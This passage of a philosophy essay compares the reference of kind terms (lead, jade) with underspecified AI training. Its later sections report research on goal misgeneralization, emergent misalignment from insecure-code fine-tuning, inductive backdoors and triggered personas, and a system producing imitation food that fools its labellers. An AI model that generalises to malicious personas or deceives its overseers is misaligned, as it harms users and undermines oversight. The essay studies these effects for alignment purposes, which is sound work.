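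His better question for the causal theorist is what evidence the chemists could have used to find out whether lead "really" included Radium G. There was some evidence, though nobody had it in 1913. Ordinary lead is a mixture of four isotopes, and about a quarter of its atoms are lead-206, the same isotope as Radium G. Everyone who had pointed at a piece of ordinary lead had therefore pointed at a sample that contained this isotope. If Radium G was not lead, about a quarter of the atoms in those samples were not lead either.

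Someone could still hold that "lead" named the mixture, in which case pure lead-206 would not be lead. Putnam noted that the isotopes of iron occur in the same proportions in all natural samples, which would make such a mixture fairly uniform. But Hacking points out that the ratio of helium isotopes in the Earth's crust can vary by a factor of ten. The proportions in lead also vary from one ore to another, because some of it comes from the decay of uranium and thorium. This makes the element a good candidate for a natural kind and the mixture a poor one. The same argument could not be made for gold, which has only one stable isotope.

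So the causal theorist can say that "lead" already referred to the element, and that chemists happened to choose the wording that preserved its reference. This does not explain why they felt free to choose. But they did not yet know the facts that would have settled the word's reference, which suggests that their lack of concern is weak evidence that it was unsettled.

#### Perhaps the word was vague

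LaPorte would reject the third premise. On his view, "lead" could refer to a kind with a vague boundary, so that there was no fact about whether Radium G was inside it. Scientists who discover that a word is vague make it more precise, and they break no rule by doing so. His own example is "rodent". In 1996 a group of biologists claimed on genetic evidence that guinea pigs are not rodents, because the closest common ancestor of guinea pigs and rats was also an ancestor of primates. Schloeder quotes LaPorte's verdict that this conclusion was neither quite right nor quite wrong on the earlier use of "rodent". (Biologists have since returned guinea pigs to the rodents.)

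Schloeder objects that lead is not vague in this way. A vague word has borderline cases in a smooth series, but atomic number goes up one proton at a time. Real samples are impure, and impurity does come in degrees. But suppose Soddy had used a machine that could detect a single stray atom to confirm that a sample of Radium G contained nothing chemically separable from lead. He would still have had to ask whether the sample was lead. Guinea pigs are not an example of this vagueness either, since they are not halfway between rats and primates.

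The objection is right about vagueness in the strict sense. But LaPorte may need only the weaker claim that the earlier use of the word left some things undecided. That could be true if earlier use didn't settle which of two kinds the word named, even if each kind had a sharp boundary.

#### Perhaps it referred partly to each kind

Hartry Field worked out this idea in 1973 for the word "mass". In the theory of relativity, what Newton called mass could be either proper mass, which does not depend on an object's speed, or relativistic mass, which does. Newton could not have distinguished them, and much of what he wrote is true of both. Field concluded that Newton's word partially referred to each. A sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on every candidate reference, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

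The table applies this rule to "lead" as used in 1913, on the assumption that it was then unsettled whether the word named the element with atomic number 82 or the ordinary mixture with an atomic weight of about 207.

| Sentence | If "lead" names the element | If "lead" names the mixture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This old water pipe is lead" | True | True | True |
| "Gold is lead" | False | False | False |
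| "Radium G is lead" | True | False | Neither |

Soddy and Russell would then both have been free to choose, and everybody's statements about pipes would have been true all along. The rule works equally well for *yù* if the word's use before the Burmese trade fitted both nephrite and carving stones in general.

Schloeder acknowledges that Field's theory does not include the principle he is attacking, but thinks it fails to explain open texture. The theory sharply divides things into those that are lead, those that are not, and those that are neither. Scientists would then have to respect the fact that Radium G belongs in the third group. Schloeder infers that the theory would favour giving up "lead" as the name of a kind over the other options.

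This is the least convincing step in his argument. People who find that a word leaves a question open have no special reason to abandon the word, since they can answer the question. Schloeder's own position also seems open to the objection. He holds that calling Radium G "lead" was neither correct nor incorrect by the word's existing meaning, and if that is true, it is as much a fact about the meaning as anything in Field's theory. His argument succeeds against a causal theorist who insists that every successful grounding fixes a complete reference, but it is much weaker against one who accepts that a grounding can leave two candidates.

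Iikawa and Sasaki reject partial reference for a different reason. In the sixteenth century, nobody on Earth could have distinguished water from the XYZ of Twin Earth. They argue that if this kind of ignorance made Newton's word refer partially to two quantities, it would also have made "water" refer partially to both liquids. Anyone at the time who pointed at a glass of XYZ and said "This is water" would then have said something neither true nor false, but most philosophers have the intuition that the statement would have been false.

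But Newton's word "mass" had two candidates partly because the objects he studied had both proper mass and relativistic mass, not only because of his ignorance. Nobody on Earth had ever pointed at XYZ, so it was not a candidate for "water". The statement about XYZ would lack a truth value only if "water" was also indeterminate between H2O and some broader kind, such as clear drinkable liquids. LaPorte thinks it was indeterminate in roughly this way. Most causal theorists disagree, and they can use partial reference for "lead" without accepting it for "water".

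Mark Wilson, whose 1982 work Iikawa and Sasaki discuss, emphasised how much a word's use can depend on the order of events. He imagined druids stranded on a desert island who speak something like Old English. The first aeroplane they see is in flight, and they call it a "bird". If they had first found it crashed in the jungle, they would have called it a "house". Neither use would have seemed to them like a change of meaning. It is therefore hard to believe that "bird" already included or excluded aeroplanes before one appeared.

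### Can later speakers settle what earlier ones meant?

Temporal externalists give the druids' later decisions a larger role, because they hold that what a word referred to at one time can depend partly on what people do afterwards. Their standard example is platinum. In the eighteenth century, people identified gold by the fact that it dissolves only in aqua regia. Platinum does the same, but Europeans distinguished it from gold when they began to study it. Temporal externalists think that if Europeans had instead called platinum a variety of gold, the word "gold" would have included platinum even when used by people who had died long before.

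Iikawa and Sasaki's description theory is a version of this idea. They hold that a kind term refers to whatever uniquely fits the future theory's core causal description. This description, such as "consists of H2O", states the property that explains the kind's other properties. Later scientists decide which description is the core one. Antoine Lavoisier, for example, falsely believed that oxygen was the source of all acids. He still referred to oxygen, because he also described experiments that produce it, and modern chemists accept and can explain those descriptions.

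The account fits Soddy's case. There is a fact about whether Radium G was lead in 1913, and the chemists' decision helped to determine that fact. Iikawa and Sasaki can therefore reject Schloeder's first premise without treating the chemists' choice as a change of meaning. The account would also solve part of the qua problem, because whoever introduced "echidna" need not have had anything in mind that excluded platypuses, as long as later zoologists used the word for a group that excludes them.

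The drawback is that what earlier speakers said depends on choices others make later. Russell's suggestion that Radium G was not lead turned out to be false only because other chemists came to prefer a different wording over the following decade. If they had preferred his, he would have been right, even with the same beliefs about the same atoms.

Iikawa and Sasaki accept that reference is always provisional, since scientists may revise any theory. Liu and colleagues want gemmologists everywhere to replace "jadeite" with *fei cui*. Suppose this succeeded and, a century from now, English speakers reserved "jade" for nephrite. Iikawa and Sasaki's account would then seem to imply that the bright green stones in today's museums had never been jade, even though every jeweller now says they are. Different communities might also make different decisions, and the account would then need a reason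 to prefer one. Iikawa and Sasaki's test is whether the later speakers are disposed to identify their word with the earlier one, but Chinese carvers and European mineralogists could both pass it.

In a 2022 paper, Reinikainen raised two further objections to temporal externalism. The first is that people can wrongly believe that their predecessors meant the same as they do, and the theory must allow for this. Iikawa and Sasaki have a fair answer, which is that later chemists could be wrong about, for example, which experiment Lavoisier performed, and if the real one did not isolate oxygen, their theory would fail to determine what he was referring to.

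The second objection is that later events can't help explain why anybody used a word as they did, because the speaker's earlier behaviour and state of mind are enough. Iikawa and Sasaki answer that we need later theories to judge whether the earlier speakers succeeded in referring to anything. That is true, but it doesn't show that the later theories made them succeed. A doctor today may use genetics to identify the disease that killed somebody in 1600, but genetics didn't make it that disease. Later chemistry could likewise be a way to find out what "water" already referred to, given that every sample was H2O.

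When the samples and the speakers' habits left two candidate kinds, no fact at the time settled which one the word named. In those cases, temporal externalism and partial reference agree about everything people did, and disagree only about whether to call their early statements true or false, or neither. "Neither" seems preferable, because otherwise a statement made in 1700 could get its truth value only when somebody later opened a mine in Burma.

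## Does an AI trained on examples of something valued face the same problem?

When the Burmese stone reached China, carvers could argue about it and decide what to call it. A machine-learning system also encounters things unlike its examples, but it responds to them however its training has disposed it to, and people may not notice that there was anything to decide.

Developers often want a system to recognise or pursue something they can't define, so they give it examples. Training adjusts the system until it handles the examples well, and the system then applies what it has learned to new situations. The parts of this process correspond fairly closely to those of naming from samples.

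| Introducing a word | Training a system |
|---|---|
| Samples | Examples that the trainer marks as good |
| Foils | Examples that the trainer marks as bad |
| The kind that the word names | The rule that the system learns |
| Objects that nobody has presented | Situations outside the training data |

A "rule" here is just a pattern in how the system behaves, and the system need not represent it anywhere. Examples are underspecified if more than one rule fits them equally well. Like *nephrite* and *amphibole*, such rules match on every example but differ in some other case.

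### Tanks, sandwiches and smiling puppets

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, described this difficulty before anyone had demonstrated it in a system that pursues goals. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagined a powerful system that learns what people value from outcomes with high or low ratings. The high-rated examples are real cases of happy people, and the low-rated ones are cases of pointless suffering. These examples fit both the rule that happy people are valuable and the rule that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. A system that learned the second rule might fill the world with animatronic puppets. A single low-rated example of such a puppet would have ruled out the second rule. Soares thought trainers could easily omit such an example because it would never occur to them that the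 system needed it.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists "inductive ambiguity identification" among eight research problems. The task is to build systems that detect when their training data leave a new case badly underdetermined, and then ask a person about it. The paper's main illustration is an old story about the US army training a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did remarkably well, but researchers then found that all the photos of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, and that the network had learned to sort pictures by brightness.

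Soares tells the story too, but in his version the photographs show woods with and without hidden tanks. Both versions call it a parable, and it may not describe a real experiment. Taylor and colleagues add a less famous case, which the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them about, from his own laboratory. His colleagues had prepared microscope slides of different types of bug on different days, and a classifier learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

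In another of their examples, the ambiguity is harder to remove. Trainers want a system to put food in a room, so they give it readings from a camera and a scale, with labels from a person who can see the room. The data fit the rule "put food in the room", but also the rule "put something in the room that the camera, the scale and the person will take for food". An imitation sandwich labelled as bad would exclude the second rule. But an imitation good enough to matter would also fool the labeller, who would record it as a sample rather than a foil.

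### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the effect deliberately in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system (the "agent") receives a numerical reward for some results of its actions and gradually learns to act in ways that earn more. Their agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

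The rules "go to the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged the obstacles skilfully, so they call the result goal misgeneralization rather than a loss of ability.

The agent might also have learned "go to the wall", so the researchers tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the character was touching the wall. Two components of the same system had therefore learned different rules from the same levels, and neither rule was the intended one.

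Counting coins would have been a poor way to find out which rule the agent had learned, because rival rules can produce the same moves much of the time, even in a test designed to separate them. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at staying alive. When it missed a coin, it kept running.

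The rule the agent learns is not arbitrary, however. Langosco and colleagues found that it pursued the coin far more often if just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) scattered the coins over only the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then did well with coins placed anywhere. Those training levels also fitted the gerrymandered rule "go to the coin if it is in the last fifth, and otherwise go right". The agent did not learn that rule, much as people generalise with "green" rather than "grue".

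*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds that attempts to explain why neural networks generalise so well all appeal to a similar idea, a preference for the simpler of the many possible models that fit the data perfectly. Such a preference would exclude gerrymandered rules, but the simplest remaining rule may not be the one the trainers wanted. For example, an agent meant to learn "go to the coin" could instead learn "go right", which is presumably simpler.

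A second game involves a choice like the one between nephrite and green stones. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it generalised by colour rather than shape. The researchers call this misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

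### Insecure code and old bird names

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous quantity of text, a stage called pretraining. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 6,000 examples are enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf, they found such answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight questions they had selected, and in 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

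The examples fitted both the narrow rule "write insecure code when asked for code" and something like the broader rule "act as a malicious assistant would", and the model moved some way towards the broader one. A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this description. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Providing flawed code to a teacher who asked for it is not a sign of malice, so the examples no longer fitted the broader rule. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) mentions a further control in which secure code did not produce the broad misalignment.

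Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), the model took on a nineteenth-century persona even when the subject wasn't birds. It had adopted a rule closer to "answer as if this were the nineteenth century" than to the obvious one, "use old names for birds". None of the examples was malicious, and the broader rule was not a foolish one to infer from them, since a person who came across a list of such names would also guess that the list was old.

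Political opinions spread in the same way. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The answers were consistent with both "take this view of economics" and "take right-wing views". The model shifted to the right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, while its answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing barely changed. Training on left-leaning answers to the same questions shifted it to the left.

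Yet "take right-wing views" doesn't describe the whole change. Graham and colleagues also used two sets of 85 prompts to draw out extreme opinions, and scored the replies from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised the right-leaning model's score from 0.09 to 0.28 on the right-wing set and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the left-wing set. Many of these prompts push hard towards an extreme answer, so the model may also have become more likely to go along with whatever a prompt suggests.

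### Did the model learn one rule?

A model that gives malicious answers a fifth of the time follows neither "act maliciously" nor "write insecure code" exactly, just as the people who saw a single Dalmatian called a "fep" did not follow any one rule exactly.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread is a matter of degree. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the training examples in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, nearer prompts tended to draw more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Models merely told to be evil showed no such pattern. Format also mattered, since rewriting bad advice as code led to significantly fewer misaligned answers even though the content stayed the same.

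Other results also count against a single hidden lesson that every model extracts:

- *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can be misaligned in entirely different ways.
- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Models mastered the coding task before they became misaligned, so in some cases trainers could have stopped while the narrow rule still described the behaviour.
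- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces one apparent finding, that a few good examples quickly undo the damage, largely to a difference in the length of the responses.

Still, these models can learn the narrow rule. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models that give bad medical advice but answer other questions normally. Their trainers achieved this by penalising changes in behaviour elsewhere. In the later conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that the broad rule is a more stable and more efficient solution than the narrow one. So the examples are consistent with both rules, and something about the learner favours the broad one.

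People are not good at predicting which rule that will be. Soligo and colleagues mention a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read training data and pick out a side effect from a list. The researchers chose correctly in 63 per cent of trials, where guessing would have given 50. Ye and colleagues had looked for data with surprising effects, so the researchers might do better with ordinary data. Even so, a trainer who thinks the examples make the intended rule obvious has little reason to be confident that the AI will learn it.

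### Concepts that the model already has

The hybrid theory of reference faced a problem because it required the first namers to have a category such as *animal* before they could name anything. A pretrained language model already has many such categories before fine-tuning, because pretraining exposed it to an immense number of human distinctions. The fine-tuning examples need only favour one of them.

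On one account, the most important of these concern characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the persona selection model, according to which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Training on examples of unexplained insecure code would then favour a different character, the sort who would write it.

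Nadaf looked for such a character in one 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model process the same text as a reckless speaker's words and as a cautious speaker's, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Much of the difference was the same across four unrelated subjects, including code and sport. Blocking that shared pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to none, and adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4 per cent.

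This is good evidence that the pattern matters, but blocking it also removed the narrow behaviour that the examples taught, so the pattern doesn't carry only the broad rule. Nadaf's model also didn't reproduce the result of the educational control in its answers. It gave misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of cases after training on insecure code, and in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version.

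Li and colleagues reject talk of personas, but their distances come from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that such activity could predict how aligned particular answers would be after fine-tuning. Both sides therefore accept that what is already in the model helps determine what it learns from the examples. They disagree about whether the model already has a set of personas or only a measure of which things are alike.

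Pretraining may also change which rules count as simple. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) suggests that a pretrained model has already learned structure that it would otherwise have to learn from the examples, so it can learn complex rules from less data. The rule "Answer as if this were the nineteenth century" would be very complicated for a system that knew only some names of birds, but it may be the easier of the two rules for a model trained on a lot of Victorian prose.

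### What trainers mean and what a system tracks

The comparison with naming leaves out an important difference. Someone who introduces "echidna" by pointing gives a meaning to a word that has none, but the people who trained the CoinRun agent already had the word "coin", and it referred to coins. The qua problem therefore involves one question, while training involves two: what the trainers mean and what the system tracks.

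Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. Even if Devitt and Sterelny are right that a namer must think of the sample under a category, the CoinRun researchers were thinking of the coin as a coin, and their agent still ran past it. Nor would anyone conclude from the agent's behaviour that the word "coin" had meant the right-hand end of the level.

In this respect, training is more like the experiments with Mr Frog than like a baptism, because Mr Frog's words already meant something that a learner could get wrong. This also explains the condition that Langosco and colleagues attached to the yellow gem. If the trainers had never considered whether they wanted yellow things or diagonal lines, nothing they meant excluded the gem, so the agent made no mistake.

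Language models complicate the question because they also use their trainers' words. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) apply Quine's "gavagai" example to these models and warn that a shared word does not guarantee a shared concept. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves.

On the causal theory, a language model may borrow "harmless" from the people whose writing it learned from, as Putnam borrowed "elm", and its word would then refer to harmless things. (Kripke required a borrower to intend to keep the word's reference, and it is debatable whether a model can.) But Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and the model might be just as bad at picking out harmless things. Developers need it to act on the right distinction, and borrowed reference doesn't ensure that it will.

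### Is there a nature to find?

In Kripke's account, the people who named gold intended the word to apply to whatever substance their samples were. Ordinary training includes no such intention. It rewards a system for its responses to its inputs, so a rule about appearances gets the same reward as a rule about underlying natures if the two agree on the examples. The system may well have learned a rule that counts the imitation sandwich as food, even though the word "food", as its trainers use it, doesn't apply to the sandwich.

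Soares considered a system that does model hidden structure. Its programmers want it to make diamond, so they label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then adopts a better physics, in which the basic things are protons, neutrons and electrons. If its goal refers to atoms as basic things, it may no longer find any carbon in the world. People went through a similar change when physicists discovered the nucleus, but nobody lost the ability to talk about gold.

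Soares concluded that a system needs a way to find what the labels in its training data refer to, and that this method must keep working when the system's model of the world changes. He was in effect asking for the kind of reference that Kripke and Putnam described. But a machine with such a method would also face the qua problem, because every diamond is also a crystal and a piece of carbon.

Diamond at least has a structure for the method to find. Developers more often want a model to be helpful and harmless, and it is far from clear that helpful answers share anything comparable. One may explain a tax form and another may tell somebody that his business plan will fail. They seem to share a relation to the needs of the person asking, which studying the answers alone would not reveal. Some moral realists, such as the philosopher Richard Boyd, have argued that "good" picks out a natural property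 in roughly the way that "water" does. If "harmless" worked like that, a system could in principle discover that some of its own examples were misclassified, as chemists discovered that fool's gold is not gold.

If "harmless" is more like "jade", some cases will have no answer until people choose one. Suppose every example of a harmless response to a dangerous request is a refusal. The examples fit both "avoid causing harm" and "avoid dangerous subjects", but these call for different responses when a worried parent asks how much of a medicine is poisonous to a child. Most developers would say they had meant "avoid causing harm". They might find it harder to say what they had meant for a novelist who asks the same question for a murder scene.

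## Can descriptions, contrast cases or questions settle what an AI learns?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on answers that people have rated as helpful. In every example, the user has said something correct or proposed something sensible, so the helpful answer also agrees with her. One user asks whether 32 is the greatest common divisor of 192 and 160, which it is. Another plans to back up her files before updating her computer. These examples fit the rule "help the user", but they also fit "agree with the user" and "correct arithmetic errors, otherwise agree". These three rules give different results in new cases.

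| New case | "Help the user" | "Agree with the user" | "Correct arithmetic, otherwise agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says the greatest common divisor of 48 and 36 is 6 (it is 12) | Correct her | Agree | Correct her |
| Her business plan will fail | Warn her | Agree | Agree |
| Her business plan is sound | Agree | Agree | Agree |

The developer could add a description of what he wants, much as the hybrid theory requires a description in the namer's mind. He could add contrast cases, such as an answer that corrects a user's sum, and these would work like foils. Or the system could detect that several rules fit the examples and ask him which he meant.

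### Stating the rule

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested the effect of descriptions on two versions of GPT-3, an early large language model. They put 16 labelled examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, and had the model label a new one. In one test, every example labelled 1 was a favourable film review and every example labelled 0 was an unfavourable restaurant review, so the labels could stand for either the opinion or the subject. The model's label for a favourable restaurant review showed which rule it was following.

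The models generally went by the opinion. For this and other pairs of rules, the researchers tried to steer the models towards the less usual rule, such as going by a review's subject, length or punctuation. The table shows how often the models followed that rule, averaged over all pairs.

| Addition to the prompt | Base model | Model trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 30.5% |
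| An instruction stating the rule | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Labels that hint at the rule, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An explanation of each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Contrast cases as half of the examples | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The instruction had no effect on the base model. It helped the other model considerably, but that model still followed the wrong rule almost half the time. The effect also depended on which feature the instruction named. In a task with pairs of sentences, an instruction to go by genre raised the model's score from 28.7 to 70.7 per cent, while an instruction to go by how many words the sentences shared lowered it from 39.2 to 35.4 per cent.

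Both models are long out of date, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would behave. They do show that a model can receive an accurate description of the intended rule and still follow a different one.

### Describing the rule that nobody wants

In October 2025, two groups published a less obvious way to use descriptions, called inoculation prompting. Developers instruct the model during training to do the thing they don't want it to learn, then remove the instruction afterward.

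In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on solutions to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned to write in Spanish and in capitals, even on other subjects. The researchers then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of each example. When tested without that instruction, the new model reliably answered in English, but still often in capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead produced a model that answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals. Every example had both properties, so only the instruction could have determined which one the model generalised.

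Their explanation is that training changes a model less when the model already assigns the examples a higher probability. A model that has just been told to speak Spanish already gives Spanish a high probability, so training has little to correct. The capitals are still improbable, so the model learns to use them generally.

The same method worked on emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misalignment that came from three sets of examples, including one of insecure code. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A placebo instruction that resembled an effective one but didn't mention errors in the code had no such effect.

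The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), ran an experiment very close to the example of the helpful answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B Instruct, a small model from Google, on problems about greatest common divisors. The user always proposed the right answer, and the assistant praised the user, confirmed the answer and worked through the steps. The model also learned to confirm wrong answers. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this but made the model's arithmetic slightly worse. Warning the model only after training that the user might be wrong made little difference.

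The developer with the agreeable examples could therefore add a note to each training prompt saying that the user is right. The model would then have less to learn from the agreement, because the note already explains it.

But the effect of wording is hard to predict. When Wichers and colleagues changed "Behave as if" to "Respond as if", the instruction became much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced how much the model praised people, but mostly failed to stop it confirming wrong answers. This makes sense, since praising someone is different from saying that she is right. It is harder to explain why "behave" worked so much better than "respond".

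### An instruction is also part of the example

Adding an instruction to every example creates a new ambiguity. The examples in Spanish now fit both the harmless rule "speak Spanish when told to" and the rule "speak Spanish when the prompt says anything about how to speak".

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn something like the second rule. They mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 personal questions that asked for answers in an unusual format. The answers to the 90 questions matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. After training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used that format. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In later tests without the instruction, seven of the ten gave Hitler's name in at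 most 1 per cent of answers.

But when the instruction was put back in the prompt, the models for which the inoculation had worked gave Hitler's name almost every time. Some also often gave it when told "When roleplaying, be funny!", and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the behaviour back at a substantial rate. A model that treats a prohibition like a request has apparently learned to react to an instruction's wording rather than its meaning. But results varied a lot between models, and with a different inoculating instruction, the behaviour returned only when the later prompt was very close to that instruction.

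They also retested the control experiment in which Betley and colleagues had presented insecure code as material for a security course. GPT-4.1 models trained on that version gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers presented the same questions as preparation for a class, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o. The GPT-4.1 models had therefore still learned some of the broader misalignment, but the benign explanation kept it from appearing in almost all answers to the standard questions.

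Inoculation can work better when the model wrote the training answers itself. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for obviously wrong ones. When a different model had written the answers, repeating the instruction after training made 21.6 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written them, the figure was 11.6 per cent, and an instruction with the opposite meaning had no effect. One possible reason is that a model's own answers reflect what it already takes the instruction to mean, so training has less to change. But when they repeated the comparison on two other models, training on self-written answers substantially helped only one.

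With the agreeable examples, the model might learn to agree whenever a prompt comments on the user's answer. In the most similar test they ran, Wichers and colleagues repeated the instruction after training and found that the inoculated model was not significantly more likely to confirm wrong answers than a model trained without the instruction.

### Adding cases where the rules disagree

A training example in which the AI corrects a user's sum rules out "agree with the user" but not "correct arithmetic, otherwise agree". An example in which it warns about a bad business plan rules out both, so the developer should prefer to add the warning. This applies the elimination rule for samples and foils, which assumes that the learner drops a rule as soon as one example contradicts it.

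Contrast cases in a prompt don't reliably stop a language model from following an unwanted rule. Si and colleagues used 16 examples, eight of which contradicted such a rule, but the model trained to follow instructions still followed it in almost half of the test cases. Contrast cases may be more effective in training, where a small share of contrasting levels changed the CoinRun agent's behaviour.

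Even when contrast cases eliminate one rule, the model may adopt another that they don't exclude. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and all other dishes were safe. The safe recipes were in effect contrast cases against a general rule such as "harm the user". When one recipe in five was poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. The model seems to have learned a rule wider than "poison the fish dishes" and narrower than "harm the user", perhaps "do harm when the subject is the sea". No safe example was about the sea, so nothing in the training data excluded that rule.

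Mixing ordinary conversations with insecure code had a similar result. Even when 90 per cent of the training examples were insecure code, under 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer as text in Python code, 25 per cent were misaligned. Someone who tested only the standard questions would have concluded that the ordinary conversations had solved the problem.

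### Letting the system find the contrast cases

A developer can add a contrast case only if he has thought of the rule it excludes. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, designed a method that looks for rival rules automatically. They explain it with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which a classifier could sort either by the animal or by the background. The method has two stages, which the researchers call diversifying and disambiguating:

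1. Train one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which must label all the training photographs correctly. At the same time, show the network some unlabelled photographs that include unfamiliar combinations, such as cows on sand, and penalise the heads for giving answers that depend on one another.
2. Find the unlabelled photographs on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

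The penalty in the first stage is the mutual information between two heads' answers, *a* and *b*:

I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over every combination of answers. Mutual information measures how much we can learn about one head's answer from the other's. Suppose the unlabelled photographs show cows and camels on grass and sand, with all four combinations equally common. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, one answer doesn't help us predict the other, so the mutual information is 0. If both classify by the animal, it is 1 bit, the maximum for two yes-or-no answers. It is also 1 bit if the second head always gives the opposite answer to the first. A head that reverses another's answers still relies on the same feature, so the method doesn't simply reward disagreement.

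Lee and colleagues tested the method on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared over water and land birds always over land. The selected head was right 82.4 per cent of the time on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. When the same procedure was used to choose between two separately trained networks, the figure was 36.0 per cent. Presumably both networks had learned to rely on the background, in which case choosing between them couldn't help. With four labels, the new method did better than two other methods with 128.

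It was less successful on photographs of celebrities, where its accuracy for the hardest group was 55 per cent. An earlier method had reached 81 per cent, using extra labels for tuning.

The penalty also makes the method less suitable for nested kinds such as nephrite and amphibole, which are the sort of candidates that make the qua problem hard. Suppose a third of the unlabelled stones are nephrite, a third are black hornblende and a third are quartz. A head that picks out nephrite and one that picks out amphiboles classify only the hornblende differently, and their mutual information is about 0.25 bits. The penalty discourages this pair and favours heads that vary independently, such as one for kind and one for colour.

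### Asking which rule the trainer meant

The second stage of this method is already a simple way of asking a question. Taylor and colleagues propose more broadly that a system should consult a person about undecided cases, which requires the system to keep considering more than one rule. If it has learned only "agree with the user", it will not recognize the bad business plan as an undecided case.

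Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, studied how well people and models perform when examples fit two tasks. Each test sentence had two features that could explain its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. Participants saw two labelled sentences and had to label a third with X or Y.

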